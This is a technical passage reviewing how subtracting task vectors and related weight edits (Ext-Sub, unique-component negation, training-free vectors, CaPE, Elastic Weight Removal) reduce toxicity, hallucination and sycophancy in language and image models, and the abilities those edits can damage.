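The approximation also helps explain why negation is gentler than gradient ascent. According to *Model Merging* (2026), a task vector from a short fine-tuning run is approximately a negative gradient, a step in the direction that reduces the training loss fastest. Subtracting it is therefore roughly one step of gradient ascent, whereas actual gradient ascent takes many steps and recalculates the direction each time. It can continue indefinitely because the log probability of a toxic comment has no lower limit. Ordinary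 fine-tuning slows down as the model learns its examples, which limits the length of the vector that negation subtracts.

### Is linearity what makes negation work?

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested whether CLIP's fine-tuning is linear. They replaced the network with its first-order expansion around the original weights, a "linearised" model whose output changes linearly with the weights. When they applied the ordinary task vectors to this model, accuracy on the individual tasks was much lower than in the real fine-tuned models. CLIP's fine-tuning therefore isn't linear, even though task arithmetic works on CLIP.

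For negation, however, the linearised model worked better than the real one. The table gives average accuracy on eight tasks after Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues subtracted each task's vector, so lower is better. They again required the model to keep 95% of its ImageNet accuracy.

| Accuracy on the targeted task | Small CLIP (ViT-B/32) | Medium CLIP (ViT-B/16) | Large CLIP (ViT-L/14) |
|---|---|---|---|
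| Unedited | 48.4% | 55.2% | 64.4% |
| Ordinary negation | 24.0% | 19.2% | 18.0% |
| Ordinary vector, linearised model | 14.8% | 10.8% | 12.1% |
| Vector trained in the linearised model | 10.9% | 11.3% | 7.9% |

The linearised models removed more of the task, while ImageNet accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the three methods. In a linearised model the derivation above is exact, so subtracting the vector gives the same result as applying the anti-expert-only rule to the logits. The last two rows are therefore also results for logit subtraction with a linearised model as the anti-expert. They suggest that the curvature makes ordinary negation less selective, at least in image classifiers. However, linearised models take more computation to train and run than ordinary ones, so using them loses part of negation's advantage at generation time.

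Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that task arithmetic depends on a different property, which they call weight disentanglement. A model has this property if each task vector changes the output only for inputs from its own task, whether or not the change is linear. In CLIP, they found that pairs of task vectors interfered little near the original weights but increasingly when both coefficients exceeded 1. They found a wider region of low interference in the linearised models, and they use this to explain those models' better negation results.

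The property appears to come from pre-training. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned small CLIP models from random weights, the models reached an average accuracy of 48.5% on individual tasks. Adding the eight task vectors gave 5.5%, hardly more than the 5.3% of an untrained model.

Weight disentanglement is easy to define for an image classifier, whose tasks can have clearly different inputs, such as photographs of cars and handwritten digits. It is harder to apply to toxicity, because the behaviour to remove and the behaviour to keep can begin with the same input. For example, the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed" can lead to a violent continuation or a harmless one. If this prompt counted as ordinary text, an edit that left the model's output for it unchanged would satisfy the definition but do nothing to prevent the violent continuation. The theory can explain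 why negation leaves unrelated text alone, but not why it would make the harmless continuation more likely here.

### When does negation spare other abilities?

*Task Vector Bases* (2025) proves that subtracting one task vector barely affects another task if the two tasks' vectors are nearly perpendicular and fine-tuning changed the model only slightly. Ilharco and colleagues had found that CLIP's task vectors were mostly close to perpendicular, with the largest exceptions among similar tasks, such as two datasets of digits. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) offers an explanation for an idealised model, in which weight disentanglement and perpendicular weight vectors both follow if each task relies on its own set of internal features.

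In *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse what happens when tasks are related. They study a one-layer transformer on two tasks. In each task, the model decides whether a particular pattern or its opposite appears more often in the input. The correlation between the two tasks' patterns ranges from −1 to 1. The model has learned the task the developer wants to keep, and the developer subtracts the other task's vector.

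If the tasks are irrelevant to each other (a correlation of zero), subtraction removes the unwanted task, and the harm to the other grows at most in proportion to λ. If the tasks are contradictory, so that getting better at one means getting worse at the other, subtraction also works within limits. If they are aligned, the proof gives no guarantee for any subtraction. Both tasks then depend on much the same pattern, so weakening it for one weakens it for the other.

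Li, Zhang and colleagues checked this with a larger image model that classified digits as odd or even. They coloured the digits red or green so that colour could be a useful clue in both datasets, in only one, or in both but with opposite meanings.

| Relation between the tasks | Best λ | Accuracy on the task to keep | Accuracy on the task to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 0.6 | 95.0% | 50.3% |
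| Contradictory | 1.0 | 94.2% | 5.0% |
| Aligned | 0 | 95.2% | 90.5% |

With irrelevant tasks, the model was reduced to guessing on the unwanted one. With aligned tasks, no amount of subtraction was better than none.

In the language experiment, Li, Zhang and colleagues first trained Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion weights, on two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice*. They then subtracted a task vector for the first Harry Potter book, made from the original Phi-1.5, and measured how much of each book's text the model could still reproduce. At λ = 1, the score fell by 37% for the first book, 35% for the second and 15% for *Pride and Prejudice*. With a vector made using LoRA, the drops were 36%, 24% and 14%, so LoRA removed almost as much of the targeted book and less of its sequel.

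These results make GPT-2's small rise in control perplexity less reassuring. That perplexity was measured on Wikipedia articles, which are about as far from abusive comments as *Pride and Prejudice* is from Harry Potter. The abilities most at risk from subtracting a toxic vector are probably closer to toxic commenting, such as writing informally, arguing about politics, and discussing the minorities whom toxic comments attack. A control test on non-toxic comments about the same subjects would be more likely to detect the damage.

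## Why can subtraction damage general ability, and what reduces the damage?

Fine-tuning a model to tell convincing lies also trains it to understand the question, keep to the topic and write sentences that follow from one another. Truthful answers need the same skills. The task vector contains all of these changes mixed together, so subtracting it weakens the useful skills along with the lying.

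Negation did little harm to GPT-2 Large in the experiment by Ilharco and colleagues. GPT-2 had learned English in pre-training, before it was fine-tuned on toxic comments, so most of its language ability wasn't in the vector. The danger is greater for a chat model, because it learns to answer questions during fine-tuning. If the anti-expert learned the same skill, subtracting its vector removes part of that skill from the chat model.

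In the theory of Li, Zhang and colleagues, truthful answering and fluent lying would count as aligned tasks, which are the hardest case for subtraction. They estimate alignment as the cosine similarity between the outputs of models fine-tuned on the two tasks. The similarity was 0.16 for the digit tasks they called irrelevant and 0.89 for the aligned ones. A developer could compute this similarity before subtracting.

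### When the text starts to repeat

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, documented the damage on LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model with 7 billion weights. They trained an expert on Alpaca-GPT4, a collection of instructions and answers. For the anti-expert, they had ChatGPT answer the same instructions with slightly altered facts, so that the answers looked right but were wrong. Both were LoRA modules with only 0.124% as many trainable weights as the full model. With τ⁺ for the expert's weight change and τ⁻ for the anti-expert's, direct subtraction gives

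θ_new = θ_pre + τ⁺ − λτ⁻

Above λ = 0.6, the edited model's answers became noticeably repetitive. One test question was whether a tortoise or a hare is faster in real life. The expert wrongly chose the tortoise, and subtraction at λ = 0.2 didn't correct it. At λ = 0.6, the model still answered wrongly and kept repeating that the tortoise can move "slowly and steadily". At λ = 1, it wrote both sides of an endless conversation that alternately described the tortoise and the hare as "more focused".

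The collapse at λ = 1 fits the explanation above, because what τ⁺ and τ⁻ share then cancels completely, including much of what the expert had learned about answering a question and then stopping.

The simplest way to reduce the damage is to use a smaller λ, because the damage tends to grow faster than the benefit as λ increases. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* measured both on image classifiers, using vectors transferred from other models. At λ = 0.5, negation lowered accuracy by 23.0 points on the targeted task and 1.7 points on ImageNet. Raising λ to 1 lowered them by another 12.2 and 5.0 points. Beyond λ = 1, accuracy on the targeted task and the control tasks fell in parallel, so the edit was no longer selective. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) reports that unrelated skills can also suffer in robot-control models.

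A small λ may not remove much of the unwanted behaviour. Direct subtraction worked best on the Alpaca expert at λ = 0.2 for truthfulness and 0.4 for toxicity, but the gains at those settings were slight.

### Extraction before subtraction

Hu, Li and colleagues' remedy, extraction before subtraction (Ext-Sub), tries to separate the anti-expert's useful skills from its faults and subtract only the faults. A LoRA module's weight change is a matrix in each layer, and the method handles each matrix one row at a time:

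1. Scale the expert's row and the anti-expert's row to length 1 and add them. The sum points midway between the two, and the method treats this direction as the skill they share.
2. Project the anti-expert's row onto the shared direction.
3. Subtract that projection from the anti-expert's row. The method treats the remainder as the fault.
4. Subtract λ times the remainder from the expert's row.

Suppose a row has only two weights, (1, 0) in the expert and (0.6, 0.8) in the anti-expert. Both rows already have length 1, so their shared direction is the direction of their sum, (1.6, 0.8). Projecting the anti-expert's row onto this direction gives (0.8, 0.4) and leaves a remainder of (−0.2, 0.4). With λ = 1, Ext-Sub gives (1.2, −0.4), while direct subtraction gives (0.4, −0.8).

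The expert's original row has a component of about 0.89 along the shared direction. Direct subtraction reduces this component to exactly zero here, while Ext-Sub leaves it unchanged at any λ because the remainder it subtracts is always perpendicular to the shared direction.

When the two rows have the same length, as here, the remainder is half the difference between them. Writing v⁺ for the expert's row and v⁻ for the anti-expert's, the whole procedure reduces to

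v_new = v⁺ + (λ/2)(v⁺ − v⁻)

This edit has the same form as the DExperts rule, with the expert also serving as the base model and α = λ/2. Unlike direct subtraction, it adds more of the expert as it subtracts the anti-expert. At the same λ, it also subtracts only half as much of the anti-expert, which partly explains why it seems to do less damage.

The idea that the midway direction represents general skill is an assumption. Two perpendicular rows, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), have nothing in common in the usual geometric sense, but Ext-Sub would still treat (0.5, 0.5) as their shared skill and protect it. The arithmetic may work well even if this interpretation is wrong.

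### What Ext-Sub gained and what it cost

Hu, Li and colleagues tested truthfulness on TruthfulQA, with ChatGPT as the judge. For toxicity, they used an anti-expert trained on toxic comments from Civil Comments, paired with instructions written by ChatGPT, and counted how many of 200 responses scored above 0.8 on Detoxify. The general ability score in the table averages results on MMLU, school mathematics and Big-Bench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The truthfulness and toxicity edits produced separate models.

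| Edit to the Alpaca expert | True answers | Ability after truthfulness edit | Toxic responses | Ability after toxicity edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 25.1 | 12.5% | 25.1 |
| Direct subtraction, best λ | 32.3% | 25.2 | 10.0% | 24.5 |
| Ext-Sub, λ = 1 | 33.7% | 24.6 | 9.0% | 24.1 |
| Ext-Sub, λ = 2 | 34.6% | 24.8 | 6.0% | 22.6 |

At λ = 2, Ext-Sub produced about 27 more true answers than the unedited expert on TruthfulQA's 817 questions and reduced toxic responses from 25 to 12. These improvements were modest and depended on the training data and the model. With an expert trained on another instruction collection, WizardLM, the best setting raised true answers only from 25.0% to 25.5%, though toxic responses fell from 14.5% to 10.5%. On OPT-6.7B, multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA was 30.7% before the edit and 30.6% after it, compared with 31.0% for direct subtraction.

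A second truthfulness test, HaluEval, checks whether a model prefers a correct text to an invented one. On its questions and answers, Ext-Sub at λ = 2 raised accuracy from 69.0% to 72.2%, compared with 70.6% for direct subtraction. On summaries, direct subtraction was slightly better, at 49.6% against 49.3%. Hu, Li and colleagues suggest that few of their false training answers contradicted a source text, so the anti-expert learned little about that fault.

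The paper concludes that Ext-Sub causes no significant loss of fundamental abilities. Its main evidence comes from the truthfulness edit at λ = 1, where the loss was small. The strongest toxicity edit did more damage. When the model wrote out its reasoning on 200 school mathematics problems, the number it solved fell from 23 to 13. LLaMA-7B was already weak at mathematics, so this is a large proportional loss, even though the average fell by only 2.5 points.

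At λ = 1, Ext-Sub reduced toxicity and ability by about as much as direct subtraction did. Its advantage is that an operator can keep increasing λ without the text breaking down, which lowers toxicity further but also loses more ability. Ext-Sub may also need more storage, because the edited matrix may no longer split into the two small matrices that make LoRA files compact.

Hu, Li and colleagues also subtracted both anti-experts from one model. The order makes no difference to direct subtraction, but it matters for Ext-Sub because the first edit changes the expert's rows and so changes the shared direction for the second. With the Alpaca expert, removing untruthfulness first left 7.0% of responses toxic, while removing toxicity first left 5.0%. That is a difference of four responses out of 200, though the paper describes the effect of order as significant. Multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA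 was 35.5% either way. With the WizardLM expert, the toxic share was lower when untruthfulness was removed first (10.5% against 11.5%).

### Removing what unrelated tasks share

Ext-Sub needs an expert to compare with the anti-expert. Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, instead compare the toxic vector with vectors from unrelated fine-tuning. For Llama-2-7B, they took these vectors from publicly available models, including ones trained on physics problems, clinical notes and questions about the Roman Empire. Changes that the toxic vector shares with these unrelated vectors are unlikely to be what makes a model toxic.

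In each layer, a task vector is a matrix that can change the layer's output only in certain directions. Let P₁ be the projection onto the directions available to the toxic vector, and P₂ the projection onto those available to another vector. Applying both projections leaves a fully shared direction unchanged, so the product P₁P₂ has an eigenvalue of 1 for that direction. A direction that only one vector can affect is removed, giving an eigenvalue of 0. Real vectors rarely match perfectly, so Damirchi and colleagues count a direction as shared if its eigenvalue exceeds 0.85. For two vectors, this means an angle of less than about 23 degrees. They remove the shared directions from the toxic vector and negate the remainder, which they call the unique component.

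These formulas suit low-rank changes, such as those made by LoRA. If a vector could change the output in every direction, all of the toxic vector would count as shared with it, and there would be nothing left to subtract.

Damirchi and colleagues took their baseline figures from *Model Surgery* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024). In the table, lower toxicity is better, and general ability is average accuracy across mathematics, reasoning, exam questions and multilingual question answering.

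| Edit to Llama-2-7B | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | General ability | Control perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 51.4% | 35.9 | 6.10 |
| Plain task vector | 73.1% | 17.3% | 31.5 | 7.69 |
| Contrastive decoding | 73.5% | 14.6% | 35.6 | 6.16 |
| Model Surgery | 39.9% | 5.17% | 34.9 | 6.53 |
| Unique component only | 32.1% | 5.90% | 34.2–34.7 | – |

Subtracting a plain task vector removed two-thirds of the toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts but was not effective on ToxiGen, so Damirchi and colleagues' conclusion that plain task vectors fail to reduce toxicity effectively holds only for ToxiGen. The harm to the model is clearer, as control perplexity on WikiText rose by 26%, compared with 3% in the GPT-2 Large experiment, and general ability fell by 4.4 points. The decoding method in the table, which subtracts a toxic signal during generation, achieved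 similar toxicity scores with almost no loss.

The unique component did far better than the plain vector on ToxiGen. (The 47% reduction reported in the paper's abstract is in percentage points; toxicity fell by 59% in relative terms.) However, the comparison isn't like for like, because Damirchi and colleagues fine-tuned a separate toxic model for each benchmark on toxic text from that benchmark, whereas Wang and colleagues used Jigsaw's comment data. The closer match between training and test data may explain part of the improvement.

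Damirchi and colleagues' experiment with the size of the collection is better evidence for the method. As λ increased, accuracy on the control tasks fell fastest when they compared the toxic vector with only two others, both from chat models, and most slowly when they used the full collection. This supports the idea that the shared part contains useful abilities and that more comparisons help to find it. A higher eigenvalue threshold left shared directions in the toxic vector, so strong negation sharply reduced ability, while a threshold of 0.8 discarded too much of the vector and left the model more toxic.

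Model Surgery limits the damage differently, by changing only about 1% of the weights. Wang and colleagues train a simple classifier to distinguish toxic from non-toxic text using the model's hidden activations. They then add a multiple of the classifier's direction to the weight rows that point most strongly against it. Activations on mathematics problems were nearly perpendicular to this direction, which may explain why the model's accuracy on them fell only from 14.6% to 14.4%.

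Other remedies improve the vector during training or vary how much is subtracted from each weight. *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (2024) adds a fine-tuning stage that concentrates harmful knowledge in the vector before negation. Fisher-weighted removal subtracts less from weights that matter more for good text.

### Building a task vector without fine-tuning

Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, avoid the anti-expert altogether. If nobody fine-tunes a model on bad examples, there is no vector full of incidental writing skills to clean up. They build the edit from the model's own activations, in five steps:

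1. The model answers questions under system prompts that encourage a trait, such as hallucination, and again under prompts that discourage it. A second model acts as judge and discards incoherent answers and those that don't show the intended behaviour.
2. Average the activations over each group of answers. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction s that represents the trait.
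3. For each weight matrix W to be edited, compute its average input μ over these answers. Then apply singular value decomposition, which splits W into input directions v_i with strengths σ_i.
4. Combine the input directions into one vector, q = Σ sign(μ·v_i) σ_i v_i.
5. Replace W with W − λsqᵀ to suppress the trait, or with W + λsqᵀ to strengthen it.

The product sqᵀ has the same shape as W. For an input x, subtraction changes the layer's output by −λ(q·x)s, so the output can only move along the trait direction. The signs in step 4 make q·μ positive, or at worst zero, so subtraction moves the output for an average input away from the trait or leaves it unchanged.

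For example, suppose W has strengths 2 and 1 along the input directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the average input is μ = (0.5, −0.3). Then q = (2, −1) and q·μ = 1.3, so subtraction moves the output away from the trait. An input of (1, 2) gives q·x = 0, so the edit doesn't affect it. But an input of (−1, 1) gives q·x = −3, so subtraction moves the output towards the trait. The guarantee covers only the average input, so the effect on other inputs has to be tested.

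The matrix sqᵀ has the same overall size as W, so λ is the size of the edit relative to the original weights. Perin and colleagues used λ values of 0.03 to 0.05 on Llama 3.1 8B and edited only the attention output matrices in part of the network. Their method is training-free, but each trait required generating 2,000 answers and filtering them with a judge.

### Three subtractions at once

Perin and colleagues tested the edits by instructing the model to be evil, to hallucinate or to be sycophantic. A version of GPT-4.1 mini scored how strongly each response showed the trait, from 0 to 100. They compared their method with ordinary task vectors, made by fine-tuning on answers that showed the trait. They also tested a contrastive weight edit, which is the equivalent of an expert and anti-expert pair applied to the model's weights. The table shows the results for hallucination on Llama 3.1 8B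 when they suppressed it alone and when they suppressed all three traits together.

| Edit | Hallucination score, one trait suppressed | GSM8K, one trait suppressed | Hallucination score, three suppressed | GSM8K, three suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.53 | 77.10% | 97.53 | 77.10% |
| Ordinary task vectors | 26.02 | 75.59% | 44.71 | 32.90% |
| Contrastive weight edit | 3.26 | 0.30% | 5.55 | 1.52% |
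| Training-free vectors | 1.85 | 78.54% | 1.54 | 79.15% |

Negating the ordinary evil, hallucination and sycophancy vectors one at a time lowered scores on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, by only 1.2, 1.5 and 0.4 points respectively. Negating all three together lowered the score by 44 points, far more than the roughly three-point sum of the separate losses. The combination also suppressed hallucination less well than the hallucination vector did by itself.

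Overlap between the vectors would explain this. All three fine-tunes taught the model to produce coherent answers in the same general style. If their vectors share a component, negating all three subtracts it three times. That may push the model well beyond the range in which the total loss is just the sum of the small separate losses.

Damirchi and colleagues found a similar result, although they added vectors instead of subtracting them. They combined three animation styles and a pixel-art style in an image generator. The picture degraded and the pixel art disappeared when they used the original vectors, but all the styles remained visible when they used only the vectors' unique components.

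After the contrastive edit, the model solved only 0.30% of GSM8K problems, while its MMLU accuracy fell from 68.26% to 64.21%. GSM8K requires several correct steps in a row, whereas MMLU requires only a choice among four answers, so the edit probably damaged the model's ability to write out a usable solution more than its underlying knowledge. The judge's coherence score also fell, from about 91 to 65. A developer who checked only multiple-choice accuracy could miss most of this damage.

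Ordinary subtraction didn't always make general ability collapse, so the damage from several subtractions depends on the model as well as the method. On Qwen 2.5 7B, negating three ordinary vectors lowered GSM8K accuracy from 78.54% to 74.00%, while the training-free method lowered it to 69.60%. But ordinary subtraction suppressed the traits less, with a hallucination score of 31.83 against 0.81 for the training-free method.

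When the training-free edits suppressed all three traits, Llama's coherence under the sycophancy prompts was only 61. The very low trait scores come from prompts that instruct the model to misbehave, and the edits had a much weaker effect on standard tests. The hallucination edit raised Llama's multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA from 37.6% to 39.2%, and the sycophancy edit lowered the score on a test of agreement with users' political opinions from 83.5% to 75.3%.

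### Settings chosen for the opposite purpose

Perin and colleagues chose the settings that strengthened each trait the most while keeping the coherence score at 70 or above, then reversed the sign to suppress the trait. They didn't tune any of the methods for suppression itself. They report no search over λ for the ordinary vectors, whereas Ilharco and colleagues limited how much control perplexity could rise when choosing λ.

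A setting that works well for adding a vector can work poorly for subtracting it, as Perin and colleagues' results show. Adding the ordinary evil vector to Llama cut GSM8K accuracy to 59.97%, while subtracting it left accuracy at 75.89%. For the contrastive hallucination edit, subtraction did more damage, with accuracy at 36.09% after addition and 0.30% after subtraction. That edit had reduced the hallucination score to 3.26, so a weaker version might have kept the score fairly low while preserving much more of the model's mathematical ability.

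The training-free method went through the same reversal and kept its GSM8K accuracy on Llama. This is good evidence that it tolerates a badly chosen setting better on that model, but weaker evidence that carefully tuned subtraction would do as much damage as the table suggests. A fairer comparison would tune every method for suppression under the same limit on lost accuracy. It would also retune the combined edits, since three settings that are safe separately may not be safe together.

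## Does steering away from hallucination make text more faithful to its source?

Unlike an insult, which is offensive in almost any context, a date in a summary is faithful or unfaithful only in relation to the source article. An anti-expert for hallucination therefore has to learn a tendency to state things the source doesn't support, not just which words to avoid. Subtracting the anti-expert then has to weaken that tendency in the model without weakening its ability to summarise. *CaPE* (Choubey, Fabbri and colleagues, 2021) tried this on news summaries a year before Ilharco and colleagues introduced task-vector negation.

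### Clean and noisy summaries

The experiments mainly used XSUM, a collection of about 204,000 news articles with very short summaries written by people. Many of the summaries contain details that are not in the article. Only 24.6% of the training examples have a summary whose named entities all appear in the article. A model trained on such data learns to add plausible details of its own.

Training only on the clean quarter discards too much. ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with the human-written reference, fell from 45.70 to 41.66, and the share of the reference's entities that the model also mentioned fell from 53.69% to 42.58%. The model evidently learned a good deal about what belongs in a summary from the noisy examples.

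CaPE, short for Contrastive Parameter Ensembling, keeps all the data:

1. Train a summariser on the whole collection. Choubey and colleagues used a ready-made version of BART, an early model that reads one text and writes another.
2. Fine-tune a copy on clean summaries to make the expert.
3. Fine-tune another copy on the noisiest summaries to make the anti-expert.
4. Add the scaled difference between the two to the summariser's weights:

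θ_new = θ + λ(θ_expert − θ_anti-expert)

Both copies start from θ, so this is the same as adding λ(τ⁺ − τ⁻), the weight equivalent of the full DExperts contrast.

Two automatic tests sorted the summaries. One counted how many of a summary's named entities appear in the article. The other broke the summary into small grammatical relations, such as a verb and its subject, and checked whether the article supports each one. The best combination used an expert trained on 39,009 summaries with no unsupported relations and an anti-expert trained on about 26,000 summaries whose named entities were almost all missing from the article.

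The table shows the XSUM results from the revised paper, *CaPE* (Choubey, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023). A summary counts as free of errors if the test of grammatical relations finds none.

| Model | Summaries without a detected error | Entities found in the article | Reference entities mentioned | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART summariser, unedited | 34.75% | 63.82% | 53.66% | 45.34 |
| Expert by itself | 41.35% | 67.73% | 53.04% | 44.79 |
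| CaPE, λ = 0.4 | 40.55% | 68.24% | 53.91% | 45.14 |
| CaPE, λ = 1 | 48.78% | 74.30% | 52.34% | 43.56 |
| Second model corrects the entities | 40.09% | 72.98% | 45.72% | 43.82 |

At λ = 0.4, CaPE seems to improve faithfulness with almost no loss on other measures, partly because Choubey and colleagues chose λ so that neither ROUGE-1 nor the share of reference entities would fall by more than 1% on their validation data. The row for λ = 1 shows the trade-off more clearly. The gain in error-free summaries is more than twice as large, but ROUGE-1 falls by 3.9%.

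The expert alone did about as well as the milder edit on error-free summaries, with a slightly lower ROUGE-1, so using only the expert would lose little at λ = 0.4. The combination is more useful at higher strengths, where it does much better than the expert alone.

### What the lost ROUGE consists of

ROUGE scores a summary higher for matching the reference, including the reference's unsupported details. A summariser that stops inventing things will match those details less often, and the resulting drop in ROUGE doesn't mean its summaries are worse.

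The paper's examples show that CaPE also drops correct content. BART's summary of an article about a charity worker who had admitted fraud included an invented sum of £1m. CaPE removed the sum, but it also removed the correct statement that someone had uncovered a fraud at his charity. In another example, BART wrote that Russia was marking the tenth anniversary of the sinking of the Kursk submarine. The article dates the sinking to August 12, 2000, but doesn't give the year of the ceremony, so the paper counts "10th anniversary" as an error. CaPE kept the phrase up to λ = 0.6. At λ = 0.8, the summary described a minute's silence in Moscow and no longer mentioned an anniversary.

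The anniversary was almost certainly real, since the article describes mourners gathering on a Thursday and August 12, 2010 was a Thursday. Steering for faithfulness can therefore remove true statements that a reader would want.

Steering can also replace one hallucination with another. In one summary, BART gave a person the wrong first name, and CaPE replaced it with a different wrong first name. CaPE had not weakened the model's tendency to supply a first name whether or not the article contains one.

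### How solid is the gain?

The test behind the headline figure was also used to select the expert's training data, so the edited model might have learned to satisfy the test. Two measures not used in that selection also improved, but by less. At λ = 0.4, a score based on generating and answering questions rose by 4.8%, compared with a relative rise of 16.7% in error-free summaries. A general entailment score rose only from 22.7 to 23.1.

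Human judgements were even less encouraging. Annotators compared the edited and unedited models' summaries of 100 XSUM articles and found the edited summary more faithful in 19 cases, less faithful in 14 and no different in 67. Chance could easily produce a gap of five. On CNN/DM, a collection of longer and cleaner news summaries, the edited model was better in six cases and worse in two.

Length is another possible explanation, because a shorter summary has less room for errors. Choubey and colleagues found that CaPE's XSUM summaries tended to get shorter as λ increased. They traced this to the training data. Summaries with many unsupported relations are longer than average, so an anti-expert trained on them also learns to write longer summaries, and subtracting it shortens the output. Their preferred combination largely avoids this problem because its expert and anti-expert were trained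 on summaries of nearly equal length. Brevity also can't be the whole explanation, because on CNN/DM the edited summaries got longer and the share without a detected error still rose from 75% to 83%.

### Elastic Weight Removal

Plain negation and CaPE multiply every entry of a task vector by the same λ. Daheim, Dziri and colleagues (2023) argue in *Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation* that some weights are probably more responsible for hallucination than others, and that an edit should change those weights most.

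They measure a weight's importance by its Fisher information. For each response in a dataset, they calculate how quickly its log probability changes as the weight changes, square the result and average over the dataset:

f = average of (∂ log P(response) / ∂θ)²

If one weight changes by a small amount δ, the KL divergence between the model's old and new output distributions is about ½fδ². When f is large, even a small change in the weight noticeably alters what the model writes.

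Elastic Weight Removal (EWR) calculates this quantity for every weight on ordinary dialogues (f₀) and again on hallucinated ones (f₁). It then combines the original weight θ with the anti-expert's task vector τ:

θ_new = (λ₀f₀θ − λ₁f₁τ) / (λ₀f₀ + λ₁f₁)

The coefficients λ₀ and λ₁ set the overall balance. If w stands for the hallucination term's share of the denominator, λ₁f₁ / (λ₀f₀ + λ₁f₁), the formula becomes

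θ_new = (1 − w)θ − wτ

A weight that matters mainly for ordinary dialogue has a w close to 0 and barely changes, while one that matters mainly for hallucination has a larger w and changes more.

Suppose fine-tuning on hallucinated text moved a weight from 1.0 to 1.2, so τ = 0.2, and w = 0.1. EWR gives 0.9 × 1.0 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.88, while plain negation with λ = 0.1 would give 0.98. Of EWR's 0.12 reduction, 0.10 comes from shrinking the original weight towards zero and 0.02 from subtracting the task vector. Shrinkage would normally account for most of the change, because fine-tuning usually changes weights very little. EWR as the paper defines it is thus closer to weakening the weights that hallucinated text relies on than to a more selective version of negation. Comparing it with plain negation can't separate the effect of the Fisher weighting from that of the shrinkage.

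### Four methods on the same dialogues

Daheim and colleagues compared EWR with DExperts, plain negation and CaPE on Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations in which one speaker draws on a Wikipedia passage. They first fine-tuned the 250-million-parameter version of Flan-T5, a Google model trained to follow instructions, on these conversations. They trained the anti-expert on responses that annotators had marked as containing something the passage didn't support, including personal opinions.

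Other datasets had no such annotations, so the researchers paired each response with a passage from a randomly chosen conversation. Because the passage had little to do with the response, a model trained on these pairs learned to ignore it. This worked about as well as human annotation, so an anti-expert for hallucination can be built without paying annotators.

CaPE and DExperts used the same expert and anti-expert, so this is an unusually direct comparison between steering the weights and steering the logits. The table gives the results on familiar topics. A classifier flags responses as hallucinated. The question-answering score measures whether questions about the response get the same answers from the passage. Source overlap measures the words that the response shares with the passage, and copying measures the length of the spans it takes word for word.

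| Method | Flagged as hallucinated | Question-answering score | Source overlap | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, unsteered | 24.3% | 76.2 | 78.6 | 12.4 |
| DExperts | 14.8% | 79.6 | 82.2 | 14.3 |
| Plain negation | 19.4% | 75.9 | 74.4 | 11.1 |
| CaPE | 13.2% | 78.2 | 75.9 | 11.2 |
| EWR | 18.1% | 78.0 | 80.8 | 13.5 |

All four methods reduced the number of flagged responses. Plain negation also reduced the overlap with the source. The lower overlap could mean that the model rephrased more, which would be welcome, or that it strayed from the source. The question-answering score hardly changed, so by that measure negation made the responses no more faithful.

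The drift is clearer on FaithDial, a cleaned-up version of these dialogues in which annotators rewrote the hallucinated responses. The classifier flagged only 0.3% of responses from a model trained on it. Plain negation lowered that to 0.1%, but the question-answering score fell from 66.4 to 57.5 and source overlap from 73.7 to 67.6. The model had almost no hallucination left to remove, and subtraction seems to have weakened its use of the passage instead. EWR left the question-answering score at 66.4 and raised the overlap slightly, to 75.0.

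Daheim and colleagues conclude that EWR generally improves faithfulness more than plain negation. On Wizard of Wikipedia, EWR's responses did overlap more with the source than plain negation's, but copying also raises overlap. CaPE matched EWR's question-answering score with fewer flagged responses and less copying, although it needs an expert as well as an anti-expert.

The ranking also changed with the dataset. DSTC9 contains customer-service conversations, and the source for each response is a short entry from a list of frequently asked questions. Here, plain negation cut flagged responses from 6.2% to 2.5%, while EWR cut them to 4.3%. Plain negation also had a slightly better question-answering score (79.6 against 78.4). With a version of Flan-T5 three times as large, EWR was better on both measures, and no method was best in every setting.

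With the smaller model, DExperts did better than EWR on Wizard of Wikipedia, but it required keeping three models in memory. With the larger model, DExperts lowered source overlap from 77.5 to 71.4, a bigger drop than plain negation caused with the smaller model. CaPE also lowered the larger model's overlap, to 75.4. With the smaller model, however, DExperts raised overlap while CaPE lowered it. This suggests that the linear relationship between weight edits and logit edits held only roughly here, or that the two methods were not applied at equivalent strengths.

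### More faithful, or only copied?

A model can most reliably avoid unsupported statements by copying its source. Daheim and colleagues give a made-up example in which the source passage says that the Flash first appeared in "Showcase" #4 in October 1956. A response that gives the month as November is a hallucination. A response that copies the passage is faithful, and so is one that correctly rephrases it, but rephrasing takes more skill and leaves more room for mistakes. An edit that only penalises unsupported statements does nothing to favour rephrasing over copying.

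Strengthening the EWR edit reduced the number of responses flagged for hallucination but made the copied spans longer. Across all the methods tested, lower hallucination rates tended to go with more copying, but not always. EWR combined with control tokens had both fewer flagged responses and less copying than Quark, a method that repeatedly samples from a model during training and labels the samples by quality.

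Control tokens are markers added to the input. During training, they label each response by whether it follows from the passage and whether its overlap with the passage is low, medium or high. At generation time, the operator uses them to ask for a supported response with high overlap, and so explicitly requests some of the copying.

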